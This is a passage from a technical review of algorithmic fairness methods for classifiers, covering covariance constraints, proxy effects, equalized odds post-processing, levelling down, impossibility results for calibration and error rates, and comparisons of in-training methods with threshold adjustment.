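Zafar et al. write that $\gamma = 0$ gives the most fairness possible without losing accuracy, but logistic regression normally has only one set of weights with the lowest loss, so $\gamma = 0$ returns the original classifier. They also offer a stricter version with a separate limit for each person, which can guarantee that nobody in a chosen set goes from accepted to rejected. On the second invented data set, this version reached a ratio of 0.99 with 53% accuracy.

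Zafar et al. present the reverse problem as a way to respect business necessity, but it matches that requirement only loosely. A low loss means only that the classifier reproduces the labels, which may have little to do with the job.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) argue in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* that selection rates are the wrong target if the labels are trustworthy. This companion paper, published at WWW in 2017, aims for equal error rates instead, much as Hardt, Price and Srebro do. It replaces each person's distance with $\min(0,\, y_i\,\theta^\top x_i)$, where $y_i$ is now 1 or −1. This quantity is 0 for people the classifier gets right, so only its mistakes count towards the covariance. The new constraint is not convex, so the solver can miss the best solution.

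The journal version combines the two papers and corrects a flaw in the second. That paper's formula averaged the covariance for false positives over everyone instead of only over people whose true outcome was bad. If the share of these people differs between groups, the original formula removes only part of the gap in false positive rates.

It also tests the method on about 5,300 criminal defendants from Broward County. An unconstrained classifier wrongly predicted that 35% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend would do so, compared with 17% of the white ones. It missed 32% of the Black defendants who did reoffend and 61% of the white ones. Constraints on both error rates cut the gaps to two and three points and lowered accuracy from 66.4% to 65.4%, but this classifier used race in its decisions. On records of police stops in New York, the constraints lowered accuracy from 75.1% to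 72.6% when the classifier could use race and to 64.2% when it couldn't, with gaps of similar size.

### The other talks in Lille

Zafar's was the first of four technical talks that afternoon. The second, *Fair boosting* by Benjamin Fish, Jeremy Kun and Adam Lelkes, adapted AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak rules into one strong classifier. Their best variant moved the decision boundary for the protected group after training. In *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (2016), they later showed that even "hopelessly naive" changes to a biased classifier can score well on both accuracy and bias, so good scores don't prove that a method is sensible.

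Zubin Jelveh and Michael Luca spoke next about diagnosing why discrimination-aware classifiers lose accuracy, a question Feldman et al.'s experiments had left open. Their application was predictive policing.

Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, warned against comparing classifiers that accept different shares of people. This matters for the Adult data, where a classifier that puts nobody in the high-income class has perfect demographic parity and is right about 75% of the time. The unconstrained logistic regression is right 84.6% of the time, less than ten points better.

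### Women with short hair

Zafar's constraint can encourage a classifier that is not given the protected attribute to use proxies for it. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley ran Zafar's published code on invented records from an employer who had hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women averaged 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring.

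The constrained classifier nearly equalised hiring rates by giving weight to hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience whom the employer would previously have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with less experience. The constraint only requires the groups to have similar average distances from the decision boundary, and any feature that differs between the groups can help achieve that, even if it is unrelated to the job.

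Lipton et al. found the same effect in real applications to a master's programme. Admission rates for men and women were almost equal, so they simulated discrimination by marking a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The constraint then moved 43 students from admission to rejection. Five of them were women whose other features looked more typical of men, even though the method should help women. The per-person limits of 2017 could protect such women in the training data, but they don't guarantee protection for new applicants.

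Lipton et al. prefer a separate threshold for each group. For any pair of selection rates, the most accurate choice is to accept the people in each group with the highest probability of a good outcome, and group thresholds do this. In the admissions data, Zafar's method couldn't raise the ratio of selection rates above 0.776, while group thresholds raised it to almost 1.00 with less than a one-point drop in accuracy.

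On the Adult data, Lipton et al. got a ratio of 0.31 without the constraint, 0.29 with it, and 0.53 with thresholds at the same accuracy. Zafar et al.'s curves for the same data reach full parity. Lipton et al. attribute such shortfalls to the approximation in Zafar's method, but they don't reconcile the two results. The advantage of thresholds is better supported, because thresholds also performed best in the comparison Zafar and colleagues published in 2019.

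Setting a separate threshold for each group explicitly uses the protected attribute, so it could be called disparate treatment. Lipton et al. reply that if the other features fully determine a person's group, a classifier that doesn't use the protected attribute can reproduce any group thresholds, and they see no reason to consider that classifier less suspect.

### Unstable results on an old data set

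Work by Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2019) makes conflicting results like these less surprising. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, they ran several methods, including Zafar's constraint and Feldman's repair, on the same data sets. Fairness and accuracy depended noticeably on how they prepared the data and on which people happened to be in the training set. Zafar's group averaged its results over five random splits, and an average doesn't show how much results vary from one split to another.

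Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2021) describe problems with the Adult data in *Retiring Adult*. The records come from a 1994 survey, in which the $50,000 income threshold was at about the 76th percentile for the whole population but the 89th for women. Much of the gap between men and women in the labels therefore depends on the choice of threshold. Ding et al. recovered the actual incomes and found that changing the threshold changed both the size of the gap and how well methods for reducing it appeared to work. They built replacement data sets from more recent census surveys, with tasks that cover employment and health insurance as well as income.

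### What replaced the covariance substitute

Alekh Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, apply the constraint to the decisions themselves. Their algorithm trains an ordinary classifier and checks its selection rates. If the classifier accepts too few green applicants, the algorithm raises the penalties for rejecting green applicants and for accepting blue ones, then trains again with the new weights. After many rounds, it makes each decision with a classifier chosen at random from those it has trained. The method works with any learning algorithm that can handle such weights, covers error rates as well as selection rates, and doesn't need the protected attribute at decision time. Its main drawback is that two identical applicants can get different decisions. In 2026, *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* applied a related idea to AdaBoost,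 adjusting the weights on the training examples to meet a fairness constraint before training each new weak rule.

Other researchers keep a single constrained problem but use a better substitute. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, pass each distance through a steep S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The eight distances in the first counterexample then become values very close to 0 or 1. The group averages are about 0.25 and 0.75, so the constraint detects the gap.

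More generally, if every value is within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, each group's average is within $\gamma$ of its selection rate, so the true gap can exceed the measured one by at most $2\gamma$. (Khatti et al. put the limit at $\gamma$, but that limit fails if every blue applicant has the value $1-\gamma$ and every green one has $\gamma$.) The problem is no longer convex, but a modern solver worked well in their experiments. When the curve was steep enough, the ratio they got closely matched the one they had specified, and a neural network on the Adult data met the 80% rule with an accuracy of 81.4%. With the covariance constraint, by contrast, an engineer has to find by trial and error which $c$ produces a ratio of 0.8.

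By the algebra above, the covariance between the protected attribute and the yes-or-no decisions equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap in selection rates, so the error enters only when distances replace decisions. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) uses an exact covariance of this kind for clustering, which sorts people into groups without labels. Even with this exact version, training often failed to close the gap until a smooth approximation replaced the all-or-nothing assignments.

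*Fair and Accurate Regression* reports that closer substitutes, which target the selection rates directly, tend to leave many people almost exactly on the decision boundary. A classifier of this kind can look fair on the training data but lose its parity after a slight change in the applicants. The older substitute seems to have less of this weakness.

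## Hardt, Price and Srebro: equal error rates by adjusting a finished predictor

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro designed a method that works even for a lender that buys its predictions from a vendor and can change only how it uses them. Feldman's and Zafar's groups had aimed for similar selection rates. Hardt and colleagues had two objections to that goal and chose a different one.

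The first objection to demographic parity is that a lender can satisfy it even while choosing green applicants more or less at random, which can happen without malice if the lender has little data on them. The second is that demographic parity can forbid a perfect predictor. If 60 of 100 blue applicants and 30 of 100 green applicants would repay, a lender that knew which ones would do so would accept 60 blue and 30 green applicants, violating demographic parity.

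Their own definition, equalized odds, requires the decision to be independent of the group once we know the true outcome:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=\text{blue},\,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=\text{green},\,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

For $y=1$ this means equal true positive rates, and for $y=0$ equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the condition for $y=1$. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but there is no condition for people who would default. A perfect predictor satisfies both definitions.

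The value of that last property depends on the quality of the labels. If the labels are the decisions of biased loan officers, a classifier that reproduces them exactly makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues warn that the measured outcome may be biased and tell users to choose it carefully, but their method can't detect a bad label.

### Overriding some of the decisions

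Suppose the vendor supplies only yes-or-no predictions. For each group, the lender chooses $p_1$, the chance of accepting someone the model accepts, and $p_0$, the chance of accepting someone the model rejects. The group's new rates are

$$\text{TPR}' = p_1\,\text{TPR} + p_0\,(1-\text{TPR}),\qquad \text{FPR}' = p_1\,\text{FPR} + p_0\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

where TPR and FPR are the model's true and false positive rates in that group. Two groups give four unknowns. The new rates and the expected cost of mistakes are all linear in them, so finding the cheapest way to equalize the rates is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly.

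For example, suppose two groups are the same size, half the applicants in each would repay, and both kinds of mistake cost the lender the same amount. The model has true and false positive rates of 0.8 and 0.2 for blue applicants, and 0.6 and 0.2 for green ones. The lender loses least by leaving the green decisions alone and lowering the blue true positive rate to 0.6, with the false positive rate still at 0.2. Solving $0.8p_1+0.2p_0=0.6$ and $0.2p_1+0.8p_0=0.2$ gives $p_1=0.733$ and $p_0=0.067$, so the lender randomly keeps 73.3% of the blue acceptances and accepts 6.7% of the blue rejections.

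Out of 300 blue applicants, the model accepts 150, of whom 120 would repay. The lender withdraws 40 of these offers, on average 32 of them from people who would repay, and lends to ten applicants the model rejected, only two of whom would repay. The error rate for blue applicants rises from 20% to 30%, matching the unchanged rate for green applicants, and no additional green applicants get loans.

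### Thresholds for a score

A lender that has scores can do better because it can choose the threshold for approval. Lowering the threshold raises both the true and false positive rates, and plotting one against the other for every threshold gives an ROC curve. For equal opportunity, the lender needs only one threshold per group, set so that the true positive rates match.

Equalized odds is harder, because both groups must end up at the same point on the plot. Their curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender accepts everyone or no one. But the lender can reach points below a curve by randomizing. It sets two thresholds for the group that the score predicts better, accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and chooses at random whom to accept in between. It cannot reach points above a curve, so at any false positive rate, the highest true positive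 rate it can give both groups is that of the group with the lower curve.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to results like the one for the 300 blue applicants, which they call levelling down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Once there are too many false alarms, the hospital can close any remaining gap only by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. Some of their cancers will then go unnoticed, without any benefit to Black patients.

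Equal opportunity has the same problem. In the example with blue and green applicants, the most accurate way to equalize the true positive rates is again to lower the blue rate to 0.6, which gives an average error of 28.75% across the two groups. The lender could instead raise the green rate to 0.8 by accepting half of the green applicants whom the model rejects, which gives an average error of 30%. A lender that minimizes error would therefore deny loans to some creditworthy blue applicants, rather than approve creditworthy green applicants whom the model rejects, to avoid 1.25 percentage points of error.

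Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why this is common. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some, so a method designed to preserve accuracy will usually lower one group's rate while raising the other's. They ran sample code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on the Adult and German credit data, and found this pattern in both. The disadvantaged group did gain in these tests, so they are milder cases than the cancer example. But fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups, which hides the other group's loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues would rather set a minimum acceptable rate for every group and improve the rates of groups below it.

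Hardt and colleagues had already argued in defence that the loss of accuracy gives the decision maker a reason to predict better for every group. If the lender in the example raised its true positive rate for green applicants to 0.8, it could stop overriding the blue decisions as well, and the error rate would fall to 20% in both groups. This is a good argument for a lender that pays for its own mistakes and can collect better data. It is weaker for a hospital, where the patients with undetected cancers suffer the harm. Hardt and colleagues also advise adjusting a predictor only when better features and more data are no longer an option, and by then the incentive can't achieve much.

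### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues compared the definitions using a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, covering four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender makes money on anyone whose chance of not defaulting is above 82%, so it loses about 4.6 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

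| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than similar people in other groups. Demographic parity reversed this. Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people, and the lender had to give up that advantage. Equalized odds also made lending more cautious, so people in all four groups who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan, which is an example of levelling down in the paper's own data.

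The lender is hypothetical, and the percentages depend on the 82% figure and on the definition of default. The authors count a default on any account, which is much more common than a default on a particular new loan (18% against about 2% at the usual cutoff score). They chose this measure partly because it shows the difference between their two fairness definitions more clearly. Equal opportunity can never be less profitable than equalized odds, since it imposes fewer conditions, but demographic parity might not be the least profitable on other data.

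### Two explanations for the same statistics

Anyone can check equalized odds without seeing the model's features, because it depends only on the group, the outcome and the prediction. Hardt and colleagues prove that this also limits the criterion, since two scenarios can have the same joint distribution of these three variables and still call for different judgments about fairness.

A hypothetical lender knows which languages applicants speak at home and how they manage their money. Language indicates an applicant's group but is otherwise unrelated to repayment. The groups repay at different rates, so the most accurate score combines both features and lowers some people's scores because of their group. A second lender knows only income. Income differs between the groups, but people with the same income are equally likely to repay regardless of group, so the most accurate score is income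 alone. Many people would call the first lender's score racial profiling but see nothing directly discriminatory in the second's.

Hardt and colleagues construct versions of the two stories in which groups, outcomes and scores have the same joint distribution. No test that uses only those three things can distinguish the lenders, and both violate equalized odds. To correct this, the first lender can ignore language, while the second has to shift everyone's score according to their group. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to investigate rather than proof of unfairness.

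### Calibration against equal error rates

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. The tool's defenders replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

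Both sides were right about the numbers, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. Suppose a share $p$ of a group has the outcome in question (the group's base rate) and each score is a calibrated probability. The group's average score must then equal $p$. If $x$ is the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it,

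$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y)$$

For scores, the equivalent of equal error rates is that $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups. A group with a base rate of 60% needs $x = 1.5(1-y)$, and a group with a base rate of 30% needs $x \approx 0.43(1-y)$. Both equations can hold only if $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction.

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for yes-or-no labels. If PPV is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend, then

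$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A tool with a PPV and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups would, by the formula, have a false positive rate of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

The 2016 version of Chouldechova's paper treated calibration and equal PPV as nearly the same thing. In a revision, Chouldechova (2017) noted that a calibrated score can still have unequal PPVs once someone applies a threshold to it. A lender using Hardt and colleagues' method can therefore start from a calibrated score and still make decisions with equal error rates, though acceptance then no longer means the same thing in both groups. The lender in the table at the start of this report had equal error rates, but 86% of the blue applicants it accepted would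 repay, compared with 63% of the green ones.

These proofs take people's behaviour as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that a decision maker can overcome the conflict between equal error rates and equal PPV by changing the stakes of the classification.

### Is it enough to adjust afterwards?

Hardt and colleagues use a theorem to justify adjusting a predictor after training instead of changing how it is trained. The ideal score is the true probability of a good outcome given everything the lender knows about a person. From this score and the person's group, the lender can derive the best possible predictor that satisfies equalized odds. A real score only approximates the ideal. Among people of the same group and outcome, the two scores may place different shares of people above a given threshold. Let $d$ be the largest such difference across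 all thresholds, groups and outcomes. Adjusting the real score can then give a predictor whose expected loss is at most $2\sqrt2\,d$ higher than that of the best possible one. If $d$ is 0.01 and each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the extra loss is below 0.03 per decision.

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), by Woodworth, Gunasekar, Srebro and colleagues, shows how badly adjustment can perform without a good score. Suppose group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, another feature matches it 90% of the time, and the two are linked only through the outcome. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier uses group membership alone. Adjusting it to satisfy equalized odds forces the lender to treat everyone the same, and the adjusted classifier is wrong half the time. A classifier that used only the other feature would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong just 10% of the time.

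The example depends on discarding the model's probabilities. A model that reported them would give members of one group 99% or 68%, and members of the other group 32% or 1%, depending on the second feature. Thresholds of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second would then recover the better classifier exactly. But Woodworth and colleagues have a second example in which the model does report a score but is so simple that it can use only one feature. It uses group membership, and the adjustment fails again. They conclude that fairness has to be part of training, and propose training with an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, then correcting the result with the other half. They also prove that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally intractable in general, so their practical algorithm uses a weaker condition.

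Real data may not resemble these examples. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained about 11,000 models on six data sets, mostly from the US census survey that supplied the replacements for the Adult data. They paired four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods that act before or during training, including Zemel's representations and Agarwal's reductions but not Zafar's constraint.

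Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons put adjustment at a disadvantage in two ways. Researchers usually required adjusted models to have exactly equal error rates while allowing other methods a gap, and the other methods often started from a better underlying model. Cruz and Hardt addressed the first problem with a linear program that adjusts thresholds to meet any permitted gap. To address the second, they took each fairness-trained model and chose the group thresholds that maximized its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

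On each data set, they then took the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds to reach every level of fairness. The adjusted model matched or beat every other model, within the margin of error. Cruz and Hardt gave a talk on the work at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024.

This is strong evidence that group thresholds are hard to beat once a lender has good scores. It doesn't quite show that ordinary training is enough to produce those scores. On three of the five main data sets, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may have helped by using far more computing time. All the data sets were also tables with at least tens of thousands of rows. Standard methods probably come close to the ideal score on data like that, but images and text may be different.

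Later work mostly supports them. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies in-training techniques to a finished model and matches the originals almost exactly. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares methods on artificial records generated to protect privacy, and finds that post-processing reduced bias most for a given level of usefulness. Combining the approaches seems to add little. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), training with a constraint and then adjusting generally gave results between those of the two methods alone. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still holds the older view that in-training methods offer the best trade-off.

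Adjusting thresholds can also fail in ordinary use. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's version of the method to eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education. The method narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 percentage points, but widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5. The other five large gaps also narrowed when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. Cruz and Hardt had used separate data for the thresholds from the start.

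### Using the protected attribute for every decision

The method needs each applicant's group at decision time, which exposes it to the same charge of disparate treatment as the group thresholds that Lipton and colleagues preferred. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer could argue that a model's output isn't such a test, but would be taking a considerable risk. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) counts the need to know each person's group as a serious obstacle to using the method in practice.

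The lender can't leave the attribute out. With the yes-or-no predictions from the earlier example, a lender that didn't know who was blue and who was green would have to use the same $p_1$ and $p_0$ for everyone. The true positive rates would then be equal only if $0.8p_1+0.2p_0=0.6p_1+0.4p_0$, which means $p_1=p_0$, so the lender would have to ignore the model. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) similarly proves that, under equalized odds, data that are exact for one group and noisy for the other are worth no more than having no data.

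A lender with access to the other features has more options. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) extends the theory of optimal fair classifiers to cases where the attribute is available for training but not for decisions. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) gives an algorithm that estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group and moves the threshold accordingly. A lender that used it would no longer need to ask applicants their race, but it would be acting on a guess about their race, and a court might treat that much like using the race they reported.
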